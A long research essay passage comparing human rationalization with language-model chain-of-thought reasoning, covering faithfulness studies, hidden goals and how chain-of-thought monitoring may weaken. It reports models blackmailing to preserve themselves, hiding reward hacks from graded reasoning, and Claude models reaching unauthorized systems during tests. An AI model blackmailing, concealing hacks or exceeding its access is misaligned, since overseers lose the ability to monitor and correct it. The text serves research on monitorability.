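A model can also lean toward an answer because it has already given it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model, along with a stated accuracy for that model.

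Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their first answer when it was visible.

The model wasn't simply copying the visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed its real first answer, which was always right, only 8.8% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced that answer with the wrong one, and the model then changed it 74.5% of the time. In another experiment, they said that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, and the attachment disappeared. Gemma departed from its own first choice 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

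This is hard to explain as a sensible use of information, because a second model's answer could add something new, while Gemma's own earlier answer came from the same knowledge it was about to use again. Kumaran and colleagues propose a drive for self-consistency. A simpler explanation is that speakers in the training text usually stand by what they have just said, so Gemma learned to continue conversations that way. It would then be biased toward consistency with its earlier answer, whatever that answer was.

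Gemma was also far too easily swayed when it couldn't see its first answer. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser with accuracy $r$ picks the other option. The model should keep its answer if

$$p(1-r) > (1-p)r,$$

which simplifies to $p > r$. With 80% confidence and a 70% accurate adviser, for example, it should stay with its answer. Gemma usually needed much more confidence than this:

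| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence at which it should keep its answer | Confidence at which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma tended to defer to an adviser that was right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance, unless Gemma was more than 77% confident. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice changed it by roughly the right amount. A person engaged in motivated reasoning would be expected to discount unwelcome advice instead. The experiments asked for answers without written reasoning, so they show a disposition that might influence a chain of thought, but not whether it does.

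*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) tested GPT-4o for a similar attachment, using a classic method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their acts and attitudes conflict. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him. In some conversations it could supposedly choose which essay to write. People tend to change their attitudes more when they think they chose freely.

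GPT-4o's opinions differed by 1.5 to 4.1 standard deviations depending on which essay it had written. A standard deviation here measures how much one model's answers vary from run to run, which may not be much, so even a small shift in opinion could produce figures this large. The essay was also still in the conversation, so a model that follows a pro-Putin text with a pro-Putin rating may only be matching what came before.

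The effect of choice is more interesting because the essay's position is the same either way, but the results were uneven. On one rating, having a choice made a difference of 0.77 standard deviations after pro-Putin essays and practically none after anti-Putin essays. On another, the only reliable difference was 0.37 standard deviations, after anti-Putin essays. Being offered a choice may also have changed what the essays said, and a stronger essay could produce a stronger rating even without pressure to justify the choice. Someone could test this by giving the model the same finished essay in every conversation and varying only whether it had supposedly chosen to write it.

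### Learning from reasoning written backward

Some training methods produce examples of reasoning by starting from the answer. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model learns from its own written reasoning. The model first tries to solve a problem. If it fails, it is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there, a step they called rationalization. The model then trains on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, as if it had never seen that answer.

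In the notation used earlier, the examples come from $P(c \mid q, a)$, the probability of a chain of thought given both question and answer. A model that later has only the question has to write from $P(c \mid q)$. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured the difference by how much seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about each token $c_t$ of the chain:

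$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(c_t \mid q, c_{<t}) - H(c_t \mid q, a, c_{<t})\Big].$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $c_{<t}$ is the chain so far, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. Suppose two next words are equally likely without the answer, so the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and that token contributes 0.53 bits to the average.

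An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues found that this slightly reduced the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a rescaled measure, but the dependence measured by the formula rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear when they try not to, because they have to monitor for the thought they are avoiding. They didn't test whether the model does this kind of monitoring. The dependence may have risen just because text that builds up to an ending is easier to predict when the ending is known.

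The dependence fell more, to 33.3, when the model first outlined the kinds of steps it would take, such as planning, inference and checking, without the specific results.

Peng and colleagues then trained other models on the different kinds of reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on ordinary reasoning written with the answer in view, and to 44.2% after training on the best outline-based version. Much of the drop may be unrelated to rationalization, because the training questions contained little mathematics at that level. The difference between the two trained models' scores is more informative, although the outline-based reasoning also came from a specially trained teacher model. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% after training on the ordinary reasoning and 59.2% after training on the outline-based version.

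A model that explains an answer it was given is using that answer as instructed. But a model trained on such explanations may write with the same confidence, and explore fewer alternatives, when it doesn't know the answer. Peng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they measured accuracy, not whether the trained models favored particular conclusions. Researchers could test for such a preference by giving the same misleading hints to models trained on forward reasoning and models trained on backward reasoning, then comparing how often each group invents an intermediate value to reach the suggested answer.

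## Where does the comparison fail?

Models and people often gave similar results in these experiments, but different processes can produce similar results. Language models differ from people in several ways, and each difference matters more for some of the three claims than for others.

### One mechanism for the reaction and the doubt

Haidt's comparison of the private reasoner to a lawyer implies two separate processes, an intuition that reaches the verdict and a reasoner that argues for it. A language model has no such division, because the same weights produce both a hasty "ten cents" in answer to the bat-and-ball problem and the "wait, let me check" that follows. This is mainly an objection to the steering claim, since the policy "steers" an honest calculation just as much as a rationalization.

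Some psychologists reply that people, like language models, don't have one system that makes judgments and another that defends them. Leibo and colleagues trace quick and slow judgments to one network, building on a 2007 proposal by Cunningham and Zelazo. Mercier and Sperber view reasoning as intuition about reasons, which similarly implies that reasoning isn't separate from intuition. If these accounts are right, a single mechanism can rationalize, because people do so with one.

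A single network can also produce doubt. People often sense a conflict between two answers even when they give the wrong one. In Leibo and colleagues' account, this doesn't require a second system. It happens when the network gives substantial probability to two incompatible continuations, such as "ten cents" and the first line of an equation, and working through the problem at length is a learned habit for resolving the conflict.

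Their theory keeps a different division, between norms a person can state and norms that repetition has built into the network. They propose that the built-in norms usually override the stated ones when the two conflict. Someone can argue her way out of a stated duty to give to charity, for instance by noting that richer people don't give, but argument has little effect on a built-in norm, which changes only through more repetition. In a language model, the stated norms correspond to instructions in the prompt and the built-in norms to dispositions in the weights. Howe and Carroll made the two conflict by training a preference into a model and then giving it principles that opposed the preference. So the steering claim can be stated without two systems: the weights favor one conclusion, the instructions support another, and the reasoning reinterprets the instructions to fit the first. Researchers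 can test this by changing the weights or the prompt separately.

The objection applies more strongly to treating a model's doubt as a second opinion. The same weights produce both the answer and the check, so a false belief in the weights may well affect both.

### Answers that need written steps

Haidt's students could condemn Julie and Mark at once because the verdict required no calculation. Many other answers do. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a reasoning model with 48 layers. Between reading one token and producing the next, such a model can carry out at most 48 layers of computation in sequence, however hard the question is. Once it has written a token, it can read that token back in and build on it with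 another 48. Its responses to difficult mathematics problems averaged 4,208 tokens, so the longest possible sequence was

$$48 \times 4{,}208 \approx 202{,}000 \text{ layers.}$$

For example, suppose five people hold books numbered 1 to 5 and trade them in pairs.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Dee swap | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
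| Ann and Eve swap | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A model that writes out each row can work out the next one from just the latest row and the next swap. A model that must answer immediately has to use its layers to work out the combined effect of all the swaps. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that a thousand swaps take about 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

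William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this argument precise by proving that, in a single pass, a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. Those circuits cannot track arbitrarily many swaps among five objects, unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different are the same. They also proved that a transformer can solve such problems if it can write a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input.

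These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show that a particular model has to write out twenty swaps. A model with 48 layers could in principle use the pairing shortcut to handle more swaps than any prompt contains, if it had learned to do so in training. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a model needs written steps for a given question.

When a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, there is no earlier answer for the reasoning to defend, which weakens the answer-first claim. Consistent with this, probes at the start of the reasoning predicted answers to hard science questions hardly better than chance. The self-knowledge claim is also weaker here. A person can think silently for an hour and then give a misleading account of it, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that the transformer architecture forces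 models to externalize their reasoning on difficult tasks, so people can read it.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models math problems they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that were hard to guess, so a model that got one right had presumably used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from simple ones to an email exchange in which the answer was 4 more than the solution to a puzzle. METR also measured how often each model could decode each clue without written reasoning, and classed a clue as needing such reasoning if the model succeeded 1% of the time or less.

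In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor mentioned using one. Models often failed to mention trivial clues, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. Researchers have most often used these kinds of hint to show that chains of thought are unfaithful, so those tests are mainly evidence about influences that a model can absorb without writing anything.

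METR's main result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In an invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7. This counts as faithful because the model writes out the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful, even with complex clues. So the finding weakens the self-knowledge claim much more for the steps of a calculation than for why the model did that calculation.

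A reader can often tell from a model's response that it used a clue, even without seeing the clue. Given only the problem and the response, OpenAI's o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But METR had to write an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

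The best defense of the answer-first claim is that a model can favor an answer it hasn't calculated, such as the suggested 4 in the trigonometry problem. The need for written steps rules out an early answer only if the answer has to come from those steps. The model could still steer the steps toward an answer it already favors, and a long calculation gives it more places to do so.

The range of questions that need written steps is also shrinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that people's ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning might be fragile. In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues reported on one reason in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They related what models can do without a chain of thought to perplexity, a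 measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can separately increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

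One of those changes in architecture qualifies the argument about depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly for each token. If so, the number of loops would limit the number of sequential steps per token, and the number of layers no longer would. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says this design isn't why Astra can do so much more without a chain of thought. Whatever the reason, the answer-first claim may become true of models on questions where it is false today, much as practice makes some of people's reasoning automatic.

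### Secrets that nobody chose

A person asked to think of a number can choose 7, say only "done", and remember it through an unrelated conversation. Someone else who said exactly the same words may have chosen 3.

Unlike a person, a standard language model can't hold a secret choice that the preceding text doesn't determine, because its weights are fixed and its internal state depends only on that text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a guessing game in which Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". All runs of a given model that reached this reply had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When the experimenter later asked what the secret choice had been, the answers were spread over the ten options.

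The original game contained no secret choice for the models to keep, but they could keep one when it existed. In another version, the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models then assigned about 99.9% probability to 8. When the experimenter picked an option at random and put it into the conversation, the models kept to it in about 99% of cases. When the text also supplied a reason for the choice, they later gave that reason.

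This affects how researchers interpret other experiments. Luo and colleagues had asked models at different points in a guessing game which secret they had chosen, and took the changing answers as evidence that the models' beliefs drifted. But the answers changed in the same way in the game where no secret had been chosen, and they hardly changed once the text contained a choice.

The results weaken the answer-first claim wherever the only evidence for it is the model's own later statement that it had already decided. They also show that the self-knowledge claim can differ between people and models. The shoppers in the stocking study did choose a pair, for reasons they couldn't detect. But suppose a model asked for a number gives 7 a probability of 12% and 3 a probability of 11%, and a random draw picks 7. The weights explain the two percentages, but only the draw explains why this run produced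 7 rather than 3. If the model then writes that it chose 7 because the number is lucky, it is giving a reason for a decision that never took place.

However, the text can determine a model's internal state without showing a reader what that state is. A forward pass computes far more than the token it produces, and later passes can use many of those intermediate results. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had "rabbit" available as a rhyme before it started the line. Cox and colleagues' probes suggest that information about the final answer can also be present before a chain of thought begins. If nearly every run from the same text would end in the same answer, it is reasonable to say that the model was already committed to it. The guessing game doesn't rule out this kind of early commitment, because it only rules out hidden choices that vary between runs with identical text.

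A model can also make a real secret choice by writing it in its chain of thought, if that text is still in its context when someone asks. People sometimes explain choices they didn't make, as in choice blindness experiments, but they had made a different choice a moment earlier and could in principle have remembered it.

### Reputation and reward

People have reasons to defend their conclusions. Others may stop trusting someone who argues badly or changes her story, and the moral intuitions Haidt describes come with a feeling of good or bad. Training shapes a model through imitation and reward instead. This difference weakens the steering claim, since a model that leans toward "no" may just have a habit of saying no and no reason to defend that answer.

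*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that researchers might ask why a model mentions anything in its reasoning, instead of looking for forces that stop it from mentioning a hint. If training rewards accuracy, and perhaps brevity, it favors text that helps the model reach the right answer. The model may leave out "I'm choosing B because the professor did" because the professor's opinion is already in the prompt and repeating it may not help.

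The post also lists pressures that are more like embarrassment. For example, human raters may give low scores to replies that admit to relying on stereotypes, and this could affect a model's reasoning even if the raters never score the reasoning itself.

One reply is that models may have learned to argue defensively from text by people who did have reputations and feelings. Leibo and colleagues reduce the difference further by arguing that people don't need an internal reward either. On their theory, a frown or gossip works mainly by showing what others consider appropriate. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved badly may change how the friend acts, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister, who will never hear of it. Leibo and colleagues defend their theory largely on grounds of simplicity, since they accept that reward-based theories can explain many of the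 same facts.

Another reply is that developers can create something like concern for reputation by grading the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that did this. The researchers looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from grading, mentions of the hack stayed roughly constant.

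The model, in leaving the hack out of its reasoning, resembles a shopper who denies that an item's position influenced her choice because she doesn't want to look foolish. But the shopper is responding to the person in front of her, whereas training changed the model's weights, so the model would presumably leave out the hack even if nobody were going to read its reasoning. The training run was small and was not part of any released model.

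OpenAI's policy is to avoid such grading during reinforcement learning, but it found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. How much of this pressure a model has been under therefore depends on its training, which outsiders may not know in detail.

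### Running the same thought again

Researchers can return a model to the point before a thought and see what it would have concluded without it, which they can't do with a person. They cut the model's chain of thought before a sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the answers. Because the text determines the model's state, the continuations all start from the same point and differ only through random draws. The comparison therefore works like a randomized experiment, whereas people who express a doubt may differ in many other ways from those who don't.

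Because of this difference, we don't have to infer the causes of a model's answer from what psychologists have found in people, though human research is still useful for suggesting what to test. The difference doesn't make any of the three claims less likely to be true of models. If we could rerun a person, we might well see the same patterns.

Bogdan and colleagues used 10 mathematics problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. For each sentence $s$, they ran the model 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. They then compared the two distributions of final answers:

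$$\text{importance}(s) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{other sentence}) \log \frac{p(a \mid \text{other sentence})}{p(a \mid s)}.$$

If a sentence raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 80%, its importance is about 0.58 (treating all wrong answers as a single answer). If the sentence makes no difference, its importance is zero.

Sentences in which the model planned, expressed uncertainty or backtracked had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the model was forced to answer early, after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. These results are compatible, because a forced answer may change only when the model works out the number, while an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. The point at which an answer can first be read out is therefore a poor guide to which sentence led to it.

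For example, one problem asked the model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. Deciding to check the first digit involves no calculation, but it could change the answer.

Later text also draws on these sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found parts of the network that focused on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked the work. Disabling those parts lowered accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen similar parts. This is evidence that some of the reasoning contributes to the answer, at least on problems that are hard for the model.

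#### Reasons that change nothing

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to scenarios in which models threaten to expose someone's affair. Some of the models' reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A model may return to an idea after researchers remove it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the chain.

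Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, fewer than any other kind of sentence needed. Removing them hardly affected what the models did. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, and a change from 50% to 53% in the chance of blackmail would give about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

This supports the self-knowledge claim, because the models stated a reason that made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are post-hoc rationalizations, and that the result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The second point needs more evidence, because removing a sentence doesn't remove whatever disposition produced it. That disposition could still influence the plan, just as a person may act on anger without telling herself that she is angry.

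#### Whose words to insert

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, considered the ethics or proposed an alternative. These sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context, and they had little effect on the outcome. But when the researchers resampled from the same point until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail stopped completely. The handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the resampled ones.

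A model may ignore a planted sentence because the sentence doesn't fit, even if the model's own reasoning affects what it does. Many of the tests that found post-hoc reasoning relied on planted mistakes, so an unchanged answer in those tests is weaker evidence than it seemed. The comparison may also make resampling look somewhat better than it is, since a sentence the model writes itself may express doubt and change the plan at the same time.

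*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses a different problem. A step can seem unused because the earlier steps already contain enough information. The paper therefore alters the numbers in a step twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with those altered too. This could reveal a step that the model uses only when the others fail, but the altered numbers are also text that the model didn't write.

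Where researchers cut the reasoning chain matters too. In a stock-trading scenario in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, about 87% of the chains had already stated the eventual answer by the time the experimenter measured the model's preference. The measurement therefore partly tested whether the model would repeat itself. Cutting each chain before the first sentence in which the model committed to an answer solved this problem, and the effect under study remained.

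#### Influence that builds up

Macar and colleagues tested how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning over the course of a chain of thought. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint giving a professor's opinion made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on. At each point, they had the model complete the chain 100 times.

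The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. This looks more like gradual influence on the reasoning than like an argument for an answer chosen in advance.

The rise is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any chain makes its conclusion more likely as it goes on. A fair comparison would use chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The gradual rise also shows only how the text affected a model that hadn't seen the hint, while the model that wrote the text may have favored the answer from the start. Another finding avoids the selection problem because it covers all the chains they collected. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the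 model had seen a hint, so hinted models seem to have reconsidered less.

They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read résumés for a computing job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The résumés were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Some reasons reliably changed the decision. For example, describing the candidate as overqualified or mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, made an interview less likely.

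The model almost never mentioned race or sex, but the name on the résumé affected how often it gave each reason, which helps explain the bias in its decisions. Someone who read a single chain of thought would find a reason that did influence the decision. They could detect the name's influence only by running the same résumé through the model many times under different names.

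## What can the comparison show about hidden goals?

Howe and Carroll bent a model's reasoning by training a disposition into it. A more worrying possibility is that a model has a goal nobody intended, which guides pages of reasoning without any sentence revealing it. The case for taking this seriously often draws on human rationalization:

1. A model's learned policy produces every step of its reasoning.
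2. In people, a disposition can guide deliberation without the person reporting it, or even knowing about it.
3. A policy can contain dispositions toward particular conclusions, as a person's mind can.
4. So a model could have a goal in its policy that guides long reasoning while the text looks innocent.

Suppose a model helps a company choose suppliers and favors one called Northgate. It writes that Northgate delivers on time, that the main rival raised its prices last year, and that switching would take six weeks. All of this is true and relevant. The model's preference is visible only in what it never looked up, such as Northgate's own prices.

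The premises are well supported, but the conclusion is only that a model *could* have such a goal. The human case is good evidence for that possibility. Klein and Kunda's participants had a stake in a stranger's ability and gave sensible-sounding reasons for their ratings of him, so reasonable text doesn't rule out a motive behind it.

Human rationalization is weak evidence of how often models rationalize. Psychologists picked situations where they expected people to go wrong, so their results don't show how often people rationalize in general. Even a good estimate for people wouldn't carry over to models, because a model's dispositions depend on its training. The human case is also weak evidence about the mechanism. A person may favor a conclusion because it protects her reputation, while a model may have learned to write one-sided arguments from text by people with that motive.

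### A tilt or a goal

The lean toward Northgate could be a fixed tilt, meaning that the model is simply more likely to write things in Northgate's favor. A goal would involve more. A model with a goal should adapt its means, persist when one route is blocked, and pursue the same end in new tasks. Researchers could test for each of these:

| What researchers change | Fixed tilt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
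| Northgate's deliveries are now late | The model repeats its usual argument or drops it | It finds a different argument for Northgate |
| Northgate is no longer on the list | It chooses normally among the others | It looks for another route, such as delaying the order |
| The task is now to write rules for future purchases | The tilt may disappear | It writes rules that favor Northgate |

Existing experiments mostly bear on the first row. Gemini 2.5 Flash used whichever standard of "south" supported the answer "no", but a tendency to favor one word hardly counts as a goal. Howe and Carroll's models produced arguments against principles they hadn't encountered in training. This shows adaptation, but not that the models would have looked for another route if the favored option had become unavailable.

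Motivated reasoning can also serve a goal that isn't hidden. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A follow-up, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth incident and explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected them to it.

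The models already had a goal, the task in the prompt. The prompt also included the premise that nothing they touched was real, which would excuse almost any step toward finishing the task. A model might hold on to that premise because it was in the instructions, or because giving it up would mean stopping work. Only the second would be motivated reasoning, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

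Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as severe. This is some reassurance about break-ins, but it doesn't measure how often models reason in a motivated way, since most motivated reasoning wouldn't lead to a break-in.

### How far a tilt can go

A tilt can have a large effect without being a goal. Suppose the model weighs 21 independent considerations, all equally important, and recommends whichever supplier the majority favors. If the suppliers are equally good and the model is fair, each consideration favors Northgate with probability 0.5, and so does the majority. If a slight tilt raises the probability for each consideration to 0.6, the majority favors Northgate with probability

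$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{21-k} \approx 0.83.$$

With 101 considerations, the figure is about 98%. Longer reasoning averages out random errors, but it makes a consistent tilt more decisive.

Someone reading a single chain of thought would be unlikely to notice the tilt. The tilted model finds about 13 considerations in Northgate's favor on average, but a fair model would also find 13 or more 19% of the time.

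The calculation assumes that the considerations are independent, but steps in a chain of thought usually aren't, because the model reads its earlier steps before writing the next. If the 21 considerations are really three points, each restated seven times, the majority depends on only three independent draws, and the probability falls from 83% to 65%. If every consideration repeats the first, it falls to 60%. A model that mostly elaborates on its first thought therefore amplifies a tilt much less than one whose steps are independent.

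Another kind of dependence has the opposite effect. Suppose a model has no tilt in any single step, but starts again with fresh considerations, once, whenever the result goes against Northgate. It then recommends Northgate with probability

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

If each consideration is also tilted to 0.6, the figure is about 97%. Ditto and Lopez's participants similarly repeated a medical test after bad news. This pattern is closer to a goal than a fixed tilt is, because the model's next step depends on whether it has the result it favors.

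Comparing reasoning to a vote doesn't fit mathematical proofs well, because one decisive step can settle a proof however many considerations point the other way. A hidden goal can more easily bias judgments such as hiring or choosing a supplier, which depend on many weak reasons whose combined weight is hard to check.

### Would reflection correct a hidden goal?

A capable model might discover its own goals by reasoning about them. A long task gives it a practical reason to try, since it has to work out what each subgoal is for to avoid wasted work. It could then apply the same reasoning to why it is doing what the user requested. The prompt may not contain the reason, because training builds a model's most general dispositions into its weights without stating them. The model would have to infer them, and it might infer something its developers never intended.

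Such reflection could help. In Haidt's account of private reflection, a second intuition sometimes competes with the one behind a person's verdict. But Anna can reconsider her view of Robert only because she is capable of sympathy for him. A model that finds a stray goal in itself would likewise need another disposition that conflicts with the goal, such as a concern for honesty. The stray goal could also influence the reflection, since the same policy produces both.

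Reflection could also make a well-behaved model worse. Someone deciding whether to give a stranger five dollars may consider what she would do the next hundred times a stranger asks. Similarly, a model might reason about how its principles would apply if it ran an entire economy, a case far from anything in its training. A principle that worked well in ordinary conversations might have alarming results there, and the model might accept those results.

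Skeptics reply that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers use enormous amounts of computing power to train models to follow instructions, and this disposition may be just as hard to reason away. However, a chosen goal can govern behavior even while the drive it opposes remains, as it does in people on hunger strike. A model could adopt a stated goal that conflicts with its built-in dispositions and act on it for a long time.

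The evidence from current models doesn't favor either side. Reasoning made models more honest in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, while Howe and Carroll's models used it to explain away the principles in their prompts. In both studies, the models reasoned about what to do, not about which goals they had. A more direct test would be to give a model two slightly conflicting goals at the start of a very long task and see whether it settles on one and how it justifies the choice.

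### Is silence in the text still reassuring?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that the case for unfaithful reasoning was overstated. Cox and colleagues take up a question from this work about what kinds of unfaithfulness a model's training would lead us to expect. Suppose a question is easy enough for a model to answer in a single forward pass, and a researcher plants a mistake in the model's written reasoning. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore it and answer correctly. Users would presumably prefer the correct answer, but giving it makes the reasoning unfaithful. A model may therefore fail such a test because it didn't need the written reasoning, without having anything to hide.

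Later findings support this more relaxed view. The models METR tested almost always wrote out their reasoning when a clue was too complex to use otherwise. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning should have trouble keeping a goal out of it.

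The evidence since then is less comforting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people or other models catch bad behavior are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

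凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

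This makes innocent-looking text less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of having a certain hidden goal. If the goal would show up in the written reasoning 90% of the time, finding no sign of it lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If it would show up only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.7%. None of this is evidence that the models have hidden goals, and nostalgebraist's explanation for missing text may still be right in most cases.

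### Remedies for people and for models

Some of the ways people catch each other's rationalizations also work on models. The most familiar is outside criticism. People tend to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, so an opponent may find flaws that the speaker missed. Developers now commonly use one model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both.

A critic is most useful if it doesn't share the speaker's bias. Ten monitors trained on the same data may all repeat one judgment, in which case nine of them add nothing. A critic also needs information beyond the text. In the Northgate case, a monitor that checked every sentence would find them all true, so it would have to look up Northgate's prices itself.

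Another remedy is considering the opposite. Someone who rejects a study can ask herself whether she would have accepted the same methods if the result had suited her. But she has to imagine the answer, and her imagination may be biased too. Researchers can test a model directly by swapping the two suppliers' names, leaving everything else in the file unchanged, and giving the new file to a copy of the model that has no memory of the old one.

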